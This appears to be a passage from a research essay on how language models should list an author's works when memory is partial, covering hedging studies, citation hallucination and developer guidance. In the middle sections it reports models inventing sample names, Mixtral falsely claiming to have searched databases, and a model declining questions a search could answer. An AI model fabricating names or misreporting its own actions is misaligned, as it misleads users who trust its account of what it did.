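Small changes in wording can greatly affect how readers respond. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on a model's answer after different opening phrases.

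| Opening phrase | People relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The order of the middle phrases deserves little weight, because all the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase. The percentages also aren't estimates of probability, since a person who thinks an answer has a 45% chance of being right might sensibly reject it every time. But the steep drop matters for a bibliography, because if a model writes "I'm not sure, maybe *Nine Evenings*", nearly every reader may treat the title as false, although it has almost an even chance of being real.

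Kim and colleagues advise caution with first-person statements of confidence, since the first person may strengthen an unjustified claim as much as it strengthens a warning. A model could follow this advice by listing the titles it knows well without comment and saying "I'm not sure" only about the others. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) gives another reason for caution, noting that English-language models have tended to be less accurate when they use markers of certainty.

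People disagree about what confidence percentages mean, even though percentages look more exact than words. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about designs for showing confidence. Most preferred a percentage to a label such as "high confidence". Some took the percentage as the probability that the answer was right, some as the share of the answer that was right, and some as the share that came from the cited source. One participant thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked its answer, so there was no need to check again. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

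A list makes this confusion worse. "80% confident" under eight titles could mean that about six are real, or that there is an 80% chance all eight are. A percentage next to each title avoids this ambiguity, though a reader may still think the model has looked the title up.

The researchers then showed 5,151 American adults who used generative AI at least monthly one screenshot each of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a medicine. Some of the answers were wrong. Some screenshots had no mark, while others had a confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or icons with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree…".

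Confidence marks had little effect. On a five-point scale of accuracy, people rated answers marked as high confidence 3.77 on average and those marked as low confidence 3.62. People initially trusted answers marked with percentages least and those marked with labels most, but the difference was only about an eighth of a standard deviation. Once they learned whether the answer was right, the type of mark no longer made a significant difference to their trust.

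These effects are far smaller than those in *Relying on the Unreliable*, probably partly because participants rated a screenshot and had nothing to decide. Many of the marks also appeared below the answer, where people could overlook them, whereas "I'm not sure, maybe it's" comes before the answer. The experiment measured impressions, so it can't show whether anyone would have acted on the marks.

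### Marks on part of an answer

Confidence marks on a partial list are useful only if readers treat some items differently from others. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues tested this in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023). They asked 120 people to choose between pairs of cars. The better car had more cargo space for its length, and a search tool built on GPT-3 supplied the measurements. One group saw the measurements in plain text, a second saw doubtful ones in red, and a third saw doubtful ones in red and the rest in green.

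The first two pairs were easy, and all groups did well. For the third pair, the tool's first answer often contained a wrong measurement.

| Marks | Right choice on the third pair |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| Red only | 53% |
| Red and green | 58% |

The red marks helped by prompting people to ask again, mainly where the answers needed checking. On the third pair, 19 people in the group without marks asked for the whole comparison in one query. All 19 got a wrong answer, and only two asked a meaningful follow-up question. In the group with marks, 31 people began with a single query, and 15 of them asked a meaningful follow-up. On the second pair, where the answers were mostly right, only five of 24 did.

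Spatharioti and colleagues tested the marks under favourable conditions. The red marks usually fell on real errors, and a second query usually gave the right measurement because the researchers had supplied it to the model. A reader who asks a chatbot about *The Quiet Shore* again might get the same false title.

Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, had less success with a similar signal. They gave 30 programmers three short tasks, each with flawed code written by an AI. In one task, nothing was highlighted. In another, the researchers highlighted the words and symbols to which the AI had assigned a low probability. In the third, they highlighted the parts that at least four of six other programmers had changed when they corrected the same code.

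| Highlights | Minutes per task | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.28 | 38.3% |
| Low probability | 9.58 | 30.0% |
| Parts that others had changed | 8.61 | 50.0% |

Highlights based on probability brought no benefit. An AI can name a new variable in many ways, so any one name gets a low probability even if it is correct. Many highlights therefore fell on correct code, and the programmers edited those parts about as often as they would have without highlights. Repeated requests for "a book by Oda Brennick" cause a similar problem, since several titles are right.

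Highlights based on other programmers' changes worked better. People finished significantly faster than with the probability highlights, and probably faster than with none. They kept only 35% of the highlighted parts, compared with 54% of the same parts when they weren't highlighted. The difference in tests passed was not significant, but the sample was small and a ten-minute limit cut many attempts short. Developers can't normally get such good highlights, because these came from people who had already corrected that exact code.

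Marks could lead readers to neglect everything unmarked, but the better highlights tested by Vasconcelos and colleagues don't seem to have made programmers less careful with the rest of the code. Programmers kept 87% of the code outside those highlights, against 79% of all the code when there were no highlights. These figures aren't directly comparable because the second includes the faulty parts. With those parts excluded, a rough calculation from the published averages gives about 87% in both cases.

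### How accurate the marks must be

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, varied the placement of hedges. In their puzzle, a person describes a piece and an AI picks one from 24 similar pieces that the person can't see. The researchers showed 210 people recorded moves and asked whether they would accept them. With the AI's usual messages, people accepted 78% of the wrong moves and could not tell right moves from wrong ones.

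The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece to every message and a hedge to all the wrong moves but none of the right ones. People now accepted 36% of the wrong moves and still accepted 74% of the right ones. In another version, the hedges were based on the AI's uncertainty, which predicted errors only slightly better than chance (about 55% versus 50%). People deferred to these hedges but did not make better decisions.

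This seems to conflict with Kim's experiment, in which random hedges raised accuracy. The results may differ because Kim's participants could search for the answer when a hedge made them doubtful, while the people judging puzzle moves had nothing to check. A poor mark may still help if it makes readers look something up, but not if they simply accept or reject the item.

Signals for book titles may well be better than 55%. Obeso and colleagues' best probe ranked supported details in long answers above invented ones 90% of the time. But none of these user studies tested marks of that quality. Poelitz and colleagues used hedges that were either perfect or nearly worthless, and most of a model's marks on a bibliography would be in between.

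### Whether doubt leads people to check

In Kim's experiment, people who saw first-person hedges reported searching the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the other answers. Impersonal hedges had a similar but smaller effect, which could be due to chance. Hedges did not make people in the first-person group click the links in the AI's replies more often. They reported reading the linked sources much more often than they were recorded clicking the links, although some may have counted reading the links' titles. One participant wrote that if a link's title gave the same answer as the AI, the answer must be right.

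Doubt increased checking, but people still searched the internet for only about a third of the hedged answers, even though they were answering an experimenter's question and had nothing else to do. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users, and about 95% said they checked answers some of the time, usually by looking for more information online. Asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked among the least common methods, so a mark shown by default may reach many people who would never ask for one.

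Readers may also tire of hedges. Kim's participants saw four hedged answers in about 20 minutes, while a regular chatbot user could see that many every day for years. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) says people who see the same disclaimer on every output, whatever the topic or risk, can come to ignore it. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a trial of on-screen warnings for users of ChatGPT and Claude, recommends limiting redundant warnings for the same reason. Its evidence for fatigue comes from earlier research on computer security warnings, and it calls for longer trials of whether people keep paying attention.

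Readers can start ignoring marks within an hour if there are too many. One programmer recalled a probability highlight on every second or third line and said, "it was noise, so I completely ignored it". A general hedge under every bibliography would be just as uninformative, because it would look the same for Jane Austen and Oda Brennick. Marking only doubtful titles gives readers a reason to keep looking at the marks.

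Some people also misread the purpose of a hedge. Just over half of the participants who saw hedges in Kim's experiment thought the AI had trouble with the particular question, for instance because its sources conflicted, but a few thought the hedge was there to avoid liability or to make the AI seem more human. A reader who takes "I'm not sure about *The Ropewalk*" as a way to avoid liability has no reason to look the book up.

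### How people judge refusals

Studies of refusals mostly measure how people feel about them. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester et al., 2024) compared four styles of refusal: baseline, factual, diverting and opinionated. It reported two studies, one on requests the model was technically unable to fulfil and one on requests that policy forbade. People found the baseline style, a brief refusal without a reason, the most frustrating and the least useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting style.

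The Brennick case is closer to the technical limits than to the policy limits. A baseline refusal would be "I can't list her books." A diverting refusal might add that the model can describe her best-known novel or explain how to search a library catalogue. The results suggest that people would prefer the diverting refusal, but they don't show whether it would help people find more of her books.

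In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues asked 480 people to judge replies to potentially harmful requests. People responded best to partial compliance, in which the model gives general information but leaves out details that someone could act on. A partial list of an author's works also gives the user something instead of nothing. But readers may forgive one kind of omission more easily than the other, since the model in the study withheld details that might be dangerous, while a model that leaves out Brennick's later novels can't recall them.

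### Liking an answer and using it well

People's ratings are a poor guide to how well an answer serves them. In an earlier experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues with 90 people, users of a chatbot-style search tool rated the experience 4.4 out of 5, while users of an ordinary search engine rated it 3.1. On a question the tool often got wrong, 47% of its users made the right choice, compared with 93% of those using the search engine. Both groups rated their results as about equally reliable, so the people the tool misled did not notice.

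First-person hedges in Kim's experiment raised accuracy but made people less willing to use the AI. The red and green marks on car measurements more than doubled accuracy on the hard question. People rated the experience slightly lower with the marks than without them, but that difference could be due to chance. A developer who chose designs by user ratings alone might drop the hedges and marks that helped people most. Poelitz and colleagues cite an argument that training on human ratings has already had this effect by penalising expressions of uncertainty.

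Expressing doubt doesn't always lower trust, though. *The Transparency Trap* warns that people may read "this may be inaccurate" as a sign of honesty and trust the answer more. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models* cites an experiment in which expressing a medium level of uncertainty increased trust. The added trust is harmful if the answer doesn't deserve it, and a general hedge can make eight unchecked titles seem more credible without making any of them more likely to be real.

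Readers may even prefer not to see the doubtful titles. Warren and colleagues cite research in which removing false information from an answer increased trust. If a model silently removed its least certain titles for Brennick, the list would have fewer errors and readers might like it more, but they would be more likely to think she wrote only three or four books.

### What this means for a list of books

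None of these experiments used a list of an author's works. In the nearest case, an experiment by Radensky and others that Kim and colleagues summarise, a chatbot recommended music and showed its confidence in words and colours. Accurate signals raised trust the most without encouraging people to rely on the chatbot too much, though some people may have relied on it too little. The comparison is limited because music recommendations are a matter of taste, whereas it is a matter of fact whether Brennick wrote *The Ropewalk*.

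The benefit of marks on her list would depend on what the reader does with them. Suppose the model lists all eight candidates and marks the four that are more likely false than true, starting with *Nine Evenings*. If the probabilities are those assumed earlier and the catalogue gives the correct answer to every lookup, the average results would be as follows.

| What the reader does | True titles kept | False titles kept | Lookups |
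|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 4.47 | 3.53 | 0 |
| Deletes the marked titles | 3.47 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Looks up the marked titles | 4.47 | 0.53 | 4 |
| Looks up all eight | 4.47 | 0 | 8 |

Looking up the four marked titles would remove 85% of the false ones. If the model had placed its four marks at random, four lookups would remove only half of the false titles and leave about 1.8. A reader who never checks anything would still benefit from good marks by deleting the marked titles, but would lose one real book on average. The experiments suggest that readers would do a mix of these things, and that many would check only some of the marked titles.

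Marking the listed titles doesn't help readers find the three or four Brennick books that the list would still lack. One of the programming tasks had a comparable problem. Deleting a single highlighted zero made the code pass every test the researchers provided, but the code still failed in a case those tests didn't cover. Three of the nine programmers who saw that highlight submitted code with this fault. The share was similar in the other groups, so the highlight may not have caused the oversight, but it didn't stop these three programmers from missing the problem.

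When a list leaves out books, the model can add a sentence such as "She wrote others that I can't name reliably", but none of these experiments tested whether this works. Grice's account of conversation suggests that readers would stop assuming the list was complete. But they might skip the sentence, as people do with disclaimers, or read it and still copy out the titles as her complete works. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same four titles, adding the sentence for only one group, then asking both how many books Brennick wrote and recording who goes on to search a catalogue.

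## Sending the reader to a source, or looking the list up

When a model can give only a partial list, it can name a good place to find the missing books, or search there itself if it has the tools. Naming a suitable source takes little information about the author. A model that can't list most of Oda Brennick's novels may still identify her as a novelist, which is enough for it to suggest a library catalogue rather than a medical research database.

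### The coauthors of 1,596 researchers

Kalhor and Mashhadi (2025), in *Remembering Unequally*, asked three models without web access to name researchers' top coauthors, which is much like asking for a bibliography. They chose 1,596 researchers from ten fields and eight world regions, half from the most-cited quarter and half from the least-cited quarter. Each researcher had more than 100 citations, so their work was probably in the models' training data.

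The score was roughly the share of a person's real coauthors whose surnames appeared in the reply. Kalhor and Mashhadi took the lists of real coauthors from Google Scholar, where researchers keep profile pages, and OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly works.

| Model | Google Scholar: highly cited | Google Scholar: less cited | OpenAlex: highly cited | OpenAlex: less cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
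| DeepSeek R1 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.32 |

All three models did better on highly cited researchers, usually about twice as well. The gap appeared in most fields and regions, though not clearly in clinical medicine when Google Scholar was the standard.

The OpenAlex scores make the models look more accurate than they were. OpenAlex has far more names to match, but the researchers divided the matches by the smaller of the two databases' counts. They also accepted loose matches, under which "Wang" would probably count as "Yang". With the strictest matching they tried, DeepSeek's OpenAlex scores fell to 0.33 and 0.10, so the advantage of the highly cited grew to about threefold. The researchers also left out replies that contained no list or only unsupported names, so the scores don't cover the models'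 worst answers.

### Pointers with made-up names attached

The paper reprints some of the replies that Kalhor and Mashhadi left out. Many sent the user to Google Scholar, PubMed (a database of biomedical papers) or Scopus (a commercial index). One from Mixtral explained step by step how to find a researcher's coauthors on Google Scholar.

Others gave the same advice and then added invented names "as an example". One Mixtral reply listed John Doe, Jane Smith and 26 more people in alphabetical order, from Alice Johnson to Zachary Thompson. Those names are obviously made up, but Llama gave one user 18 plausible Chinese names before adding that it had generated them at random.

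The prompt's format probably encouraged this, because a plain refusal doesn't fit a list of up to a certain number of names separated by slashes. A program that splits the reply at the slashes would collect the invented names, and a hurried person might copy them without the warning. A model that doesn't know Brennick's books should never make up a sample list of them.

In another reply, Mixtral wrote that it had "scoured various databases, such as Google Scholar" and found nothing, although it had no access to any database. This is worse than an ordinary refusal, because a reader would reasonably conclude that the researcher had no publications there and stop looking.

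These replies are examples, so they don't show how often each kind occurred.

### Sources are incomplete too

Google Scholar listed an average of 14.7 coauthors per researcher, and OpenAlex listed 171.6. The average overlap, meaning the number of shared names divided by the number of different names on either list, was 0.08. Much of the apparent disagreement may reflect the difference in the lists' lengths. For a researcher with those average counts, the overlap couldn't exceed about 15/172, or 0.09, even if OpenAlex had every name that Google Scholar had.

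Google Scholar and OpenAlex give coauthor lists of different lengths because they build them differently. Researchers confirm the coauthors on their own Google Scholar profiles, and many presumably add only a few. OpenAlex takes names from the papers, so one paper by a large physics collaboration can add hundreds. It can also credit a researcher with a namesake's papers. Kalhor and Mashhadi checked affiliations and fields to avoid this, but they acknowledge that shared names remain a problem. Both databases keep growing after a model's training ends, so some of the names a model missed may have been added later.

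Lists of works have similar problems. A catalogue search for Oda Brennick might return a beekeeping manual by someone else with the same name, and it would miss a thriller she wrote under a pseudonym unless the catalogue links the two names. One of her novels may have three records, for its British title, its American title and its German translation, so a model that counts records would credit her with too many books.

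Scholarly papers also come in several versions. For *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), Rao and Callison-Burch drew 997 papers from OpenAlex and found 1,131 citable versions. In quantum computing, 45% of the papers existed as both a journal article and a preprint. The researchers later discarded 66 of the 997 items, including corrections, news pieces and whole volumes of conference proceedings. Recent work was the hardest to cover because OpenAlex still lacked most 2026 AI conference proceedings when they collected their sample that March.

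### What makes a pointer useful

The model should name a source that is likely to cover this author and mention what that source may lack. Telling the reader to "check online" is useless, because they already knew to do that.

| Author | Where to look | What may be missing or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A novelist's books in print | Her publisher's page or her own website | Books from earlier publishers, books out of print |
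| A novelist's whole career | The national library catalogue of the country where she publishes | Self-published books, books under a pseudonym, the newest title |
| A researcher | ORCID, a registry in which researchers control their own records | Anything the researcher hasn't added |
| A researcher without a full ORCID record | OpenAlex | The newest papers; a namesake's papers may appear |

The choice of database matters because coverage varies by field. Rao and Callison-Burch searched DBLP, a computer science bibliography, for papers by title. They found 87% of the AI papers but only 9% of the quantum computing papers, most of which had appeared in physics journals. A reader sent to DBLP for a physicist's works could easily conclude that the physicist had published almost nothing.

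A model can also send the reader to a web address that never existed. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses that ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic cited in answers to research questions. They counted an address as hallucinated if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. By this measure, 3.0% to 13.3% of the addresses, depending on the system, had probably never existed, though some may have been real pages that the archive missed.

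Google's deep research agent, which searches in many steps and writes long reports, had the highest rate. The two deep research agents together had a rate of 10.7%, against 4.8% for the ordinary assistants, but that difference reflects Google's agent more than deep research agents in general. OpenAI's agent had a rate of only 3.5%, and most of its broken links led to pages that had once existed.

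When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests links, the share of broken links in the final answers fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool couldn't determine whether another 10–20% of links worked, mostly because websites blocked it or put pages behind a paywall. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the tool but kept proposing links that had already failed.

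A working link may still lead to a page that doesn't list Brennick's books. If the model can't open the page, naming a well-known catalogue is safer than writing out an exact address. A national library's name appears often in the training text, but the address of its page on a minor novelist is as arbitrary as a book title.

Even when a model names a good source, the reader still has to look up the list, and many readers check answers only some of the time. A model that can search should usually look the list up itself.

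### Whether models search when they need to

With most search tools, the model decides when to search. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, tested this decision with 400 multiple-choice questions. Half were about widely known facts, and half were about details from news articles published on November 17 and 18, 2025, which the models could not have seen in training. Every question included "not enough information" as an option.

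They tested five commercial models but could reliably interpret the search behaviour of only three. The table shows how often each of the three searched. A "time word" is a year or a word such as "recent" or "latest".

| Model | Widely known facts | News, with a time word | News, no time word |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1% | 98% | 82% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 1% | 99% | 77% |
| Mistral Small | 0% | 34% | 2% |

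Mistral Small searched on 39 news questions and answered 38 of them correctly. On the other 152, it didn't search, and it chose "not enough information" 90 times, answered correctly 42 times and answered wrongly 20 times. It often declined a question that a search would probably have answered.

The comparison between models is rough because Grok and Mistral were instructed to search only for current information or obscure facts, but GPT-5 mini didn't receive this instruction due to a programming error. The effect of time words is more relevant here, because "list her works" contains none. Adding "including her latest book" may make a search more likely.

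Requests about partly remembered authors are probably harder to judge than either kind of question in this test. The test covered only answers the models had learned well or could not have learned, whereas a model asked about Brennick has learned enough to begin a list. A familiar name might make a model less likely to search, just as it seems to make Claude 3.5 Haiku less likely to refuse, but Pathirage and Srijomkwan did not test this.

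Some models have the opposite fault. *AdaSearch* (2025) describes a small model, trained to use search, that searched on every question even when it could have answered from memory. For a bibliography, searching too often is the better fault, because an unnecessary search takes a little time and money, while skipping a needed one can leave several false titles on the list.

### Errors that remain after a search

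Rao and Callison-Burch measured how accurate models are when they search the web. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of each of 931 papers and asked for a full reference in BibTeX, a standard format with separate fields for details such as year, journal and page numbers. All three models had web search and used it for 97% of the references.

| Papers | Fields correct | References with every field correct (range across models) |
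|---|---|---|
| Highly cited | 92.7% | 60–68% |
| Little cited | 82.0% | 43–50% |
| Published in 2025–2026 | 65.0% | 23–39% |

If the models had copied what they found, fame should have made little difference. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the models often found the right paper and then reconstructed its details from memory, but they couldn't confirm this because the companies' search tools don't show where each detail came from. Search engines may also have had less information about the newest papers.

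These figures make search look worse than it would be for Brennick, because a list of novels needs far fewer details. Most of the errors were omissions, often of issue numbers or digital identifiers. Only 1.8% of all fields were invented, and 1.0% came from a different work. But the year was wrong or missing for 12% of all the papers and 33% of the recent ones, which would matter to a reader who wants the books in order.

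Copying from a database reduced the errors. In one version of the test, a program fetched the paper's database record and the model used the record to correct its first attempt. The share of fully correct references rose from 50.9% to 78.3%, and the model introduced errors into only 0.8% of the fields that had been right. When GPT-5 and Claude had to find and use the record themselves while writing the reference, they introduced errors into 4.8%. The comparison favours the first version, because the program already had the paper's address or identifier and the models had to find it. Still, the results support copying titles and dates in bibliographies from the record rather than retyping them from memory.

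Complete lists are a harder test. Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSearchQA*, wrote 900 research questions, many of which ask for every item that meets several conditions. The best system they tested, Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent, had an average F1 of 81.9%. Its answers fell into four groups:

| Result | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Exactly right | 66.1% |
| Everything right, plus wrong extras | 10.3% |
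| Some correct items missing | 13.7% |
| Nothing right | 10.0% |

A newer model has since scored about 93%. The questions are also harder than a request for a bibliography, because the answers are often scattered over many pages, while a good catalogue may list all of Brennick's books in one place. ListQA's models improved by 34 to 65 points when they received the page with the answer.

Two difficulties that Gupta and colleagues describe also apply to Brennick. An agent has to recognise when two items with different names are the same, such as a novel and its translation. It also has to decide when to stop searching, by judging whether a ninth book doesn't exist or just hasn't turned up yet. In one failure, GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that seemed to contain all the data it needed, reported that it couldn't open the file, and gave up.

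Searching can even make an answer worse. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases where a search found nothing about an obscure fact and the model returned no answer, although it might have answered correctly from memory. A model that could list *The Ropewalk* from memory might leave it off the list because one bookseller's page doesn't mention it.

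### When to look the list up, and what to mark afterwards

A model can recommend one good Jane Austen novel from memory. It should search instead when the user wants the whole list, when it only partly knows the author, or when recent books matter. A search is also worth the time when a mistake would have serious consequences, as it did for the newspaper that printed the summer reading list.

The model has to search a source that covers the author. If it finds a national library catalogue with five novels under Brennick's name, it can list those five without confidence marks, but it should name the catalogue and say what the search covered, for example "novels under her own name". A title that might belong to another author with the same name still needs a mark.

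Titles that the model remembers but the catalogue lacks are harder to handle. Let p be the model's confidence in a title before the search and c the share of such authors' books that the catalogue contains. If the catalogue never credits her with a book that isn't hers, the probability that a missing title is real is

p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + 1 − p)

The table applies this to three of Brennick's candidate titles.

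| Title missing from the catalogue | Before the search | Catalogue contains 90% of books | Catalogue contains 60% of books |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Salt Ledger* | 97% | 76% | 93% |
| *The Ropewalk* | 70% | 19% | 48% |
| *The Quiet Shore* | 10% | 1% | 4% |

If a catalogue doesn't list *The Ropewalk*, the book is probably not hers if the catalogue is good, but the chance is close to even if it is patchy. *The Salt Ledger* is still likely to be hers in both cases, so its absence is a reason to check another source or look for a different spelling of her name. The formula assumes that the catalogue is equally likely to contain any of her books. But the books a model remembers are probably the better-known ones, which catalogues usually include, so their absence should be somewhat stronger evidence that they aren't hers.

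After listing the five novels, the model could therefore write: "I also associate *The Ropewalk* with her, but the catalogue doesn't list it. It also wouldn't list books she published under another name."

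## What developers tell their models to do

A model's answer about Oda Brennick also depends on its developer's instructions. Anthropic publishes system prompts for its Claude apps, with an archive going back to July 2024 (Willison, 2026, *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*). OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a much longer description of how its models should behave. The most relevant rules are general, so applying them to a partly remembered bibliography like Brennick's takes some inference.

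### Anthropic's warnings

In 2024, Anthropic told Claude in its prompts to warn users about possible hallucinations when they asked about a very obscure subject, and when it cited papers or books. A list of Brennick's novels would probably have triggered the second warning even if she wasn't obscure enough for the first. Claude would have given its eight titles and added something like "I may have hallucinated some of these, so please check them." This general hedge would have satisfied the instruction without singling out *The Quiet Shore*.

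Neither line is in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an English prompt under an Indonesian title, dated November 9, 2026. If Claude isn't certain that something it recalls is true and relevant, it should now say so and suggest turning on web search. The warning therefore depends on Claude's own uncertainty, not on the subject, which makes an answer like this possible:

"She wrote *The Salt Ledger*, *Winter Tenants* and *A House at Low Water*. I'm not certain about *The Ropewalk*. If you turn on web search, I can look for the rest."

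But Claude would also comply if it listed all eight titles and wrote underneath that it wasn't certain of them. Anthropic wants caveats to be brief, with most of the reply on the main answer, and one sentence at the end easily meets that. The prompt also has no instruction to mention that a list is incomplete, except where newer information may exist. The line about uncertainty comes in a passage on Claude's knowledge cutoff, the end of May 2026, so Anthropic may have been thinking more of outdated facts than of badly remembered ones. For a living novelist, Claude should at least mention that there may be a newer book.

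Web search may be one reason for the change, since a standing warning about memory is less necessary when a model can search, but this is a guess. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the published version applies only to some chats with search turned off. Anthropic does not publish the versions used with search turned on, which contain the instructions that matter most for looking up a bibliography. The prompts also don't apply to the API, which other companies use to build Claude into their products.

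Anthropic is much stricter about doses of over-the-counter medicines for children. Claude should search for the product's label and check what it finds against an official copy. If it can't find the label, it should give no number from memory and refer the parent to the label's dosing chart, a pharmacist or the child's doctor. Under the same rule, a model that couldn't find an author's bibliography would list no titles and refer the user to a library catalogue.

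Anthropic justifies the rule on the grounds that a small dosing error can harm an infant and that the label is reliable. A catalogue may be nearly as reliable, but a false title rarely hurts anyone, so this reasoning doesn't support withholding *The Salt Ledger* from someone looking for a novel. It applies more strongly to a newspaper about to print the list.

### OpenAI's rules on errors and uncertainty

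The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives each rule a level of authority. Two of its rules apply to the Brennick case. The rule against factual errors is at the "user" level, so only an explicit instruction can override it. The rule on expressing uncertainty is a "guideline", the weakest level, so context alone can override it.

Under the first rule, a model that lacks confidence should use a tool to find out more, hedge its answer, or refuse by explaining that it can't answer confidently. The rule doesn't state an order of preference, but OpenAI favours lookup in other passages. It says models should try to fill gaps in their information from context or trusted outside sources, and in an example about the population of Paraguay, it approves of a web search and counts giving an old census figure as a violation. So a model with a search tool should probably look Brennick up.

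When a model has no tool, two instructions lead to different answers. One tells models to leave out uncertain details that aren't essential. If *The Ropewalk* is such a detail, the model would drop it without saying so and give a short, unmarked list. That would be fine for someone who wants one good novel. But in a bibliography the titles are the answer, so it is hard to call any of them inessential.

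The other instruction is in the section on following orders. A model that can't carry out one of its instructions should say so and follow the rest, refusing only if it can't proceed at all. If we apply this to the parts of a single request, the model would write, "I can't give you all her books, but I'm sure of these three." This is the best support in the document for a partial list, though it takes some stretching, since OpenAI was writing about several instructions, not one that a model can partly fulfil.

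In its guideline on uncertainty, OpenAI tells models to express doubt whenever it would or should affect what the user does, and to be more explicit when the doubt is greater or an error would be more serious. Models should use ordinary phrases such as "I think" and avoid percentages unless someone asks for them. When much of a reply is uncertain, they can put a qualifier next to the doubtful part or a general one at the end.

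Because this is only a guideline, a user who types "just the titles, please" may override it without meaning to. The rule against factual errors would still apply, so the model would have to leave out the doubtful titles. The user would then get a short list with no sign that anything was missing.

### Two hashes

The closest worked examples concern MD5 hashes. An MD5 hash is a string of 32 characters computed from a text by a fixed procedure, and changing one letter of the text changes the whole string. A model may have memorised the hash of "hello", which appears in many programming tutorials, but is unlikely to have memorised the hash of "gremlin". The table shows OpenAI's verdicts next to the most similar answers about Brennick.

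| Hash requested | Model's reply | Verdict | Nearest answer about Brennick |
|---|---|---|---|
| "hello" | The right hash, without a hedge | Compliant | Listing *The Salt Ledger* without comment |
| "hello" | The right hash, after "If I remember correctly" | Minor issue | "If I remember correctly, she wrote *The Salt Ledger*" |
| "gremlin" | "I'm not sure", and a tool that computes hashes | Compliant | "I'm not sure", and a library catalogue |
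| "gremlin" | A wrong hash, after "I believe" | Violation | "I believe she wrote *The Quiet Shore*" |
| "gremlin" | A wrong hash, without a hedge | Worse violation | *The Quiet Shore* in an unmarked list |

The second row is a reason not to hedge the titles a model knows well, and the fourth is a reason not to offer *The Quiet Shore* even as a guess. But a partly correct hash is useless, whereas a list of four of Brennick's eight titles is still useful. The examples also treat known and unknown hashes separately, while the model knows some of Brennick's titles as well as it knows the hash of "hello" and others no better than the hash of "gremlin".

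OpenAI gives an example closer to partial knowledge, in which a user asks why one company wants to buy another. The approved reply reports what is known, offers a possible reason labeled as a possibility, and says that neither company has confirmed anything. OpenAI counts the answer "it's all just speculation" as a violation. By analogy, a model that can name several of Brennick's novels shouldn't refuse to answer.

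### What the ranking of outcomes decides

OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Unlike F1 and the penalty rule of Kalai and colleagues, this ranking places a false title higher when the model marks it as doubtful than when the model states it as fact.

OpenAI's ranking of outcomes isn't enough to decide what to do with *The Ropewalk*, because the decision also depends on how much better or worse each outcome is. The table applies the ranking to each title separately, using two invented sets of values. Both sets follow the ranking and differ only in the penalty for a hedged wrong title.

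| | Cheap wrong hedges | Costly wrong hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 1 | 1 |
| Hedged and right | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Left out | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged and wrong | −0.4 | −1.4 |
| Confident and wrong | −2 | −2 |
| **Titles to state plainly** | The first three | The first four |
| **Titles to mark as doubtful** | *The Ropewalk*, *Nine Evenings* | None |
| **Titles to leave out** | The last three | The last four |

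*The Ropewalk* has a 70% chance of being hers. With the first set of values, marking it scores 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.30 on average, and stating it plainly scores 0.7 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.10. Marking is the best choice for any title with a 40% to 80% chance of being hers. With the second set, marking *The Ropewalk* scores 0 on average, and stating it still scores 0.10. Marking is then never the best choice, so the model should state every title with a chance above two thirds and omit the rest.

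Two developers could both follow OpenAI's ranking but attach different values to it, so that one trains a model to give confidence marks and the other trains it to give a short list without any. Confidence marks suit a reader who will look up the doubtful titles, while the short list is better for one who tends to copy them out regardless.

### The version of October 2026

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows and what it is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A model that listed eight titles for Brennick without marking any as uncertain would not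 meet that standard. A refusal, a partial list and a lookup could all meet it.

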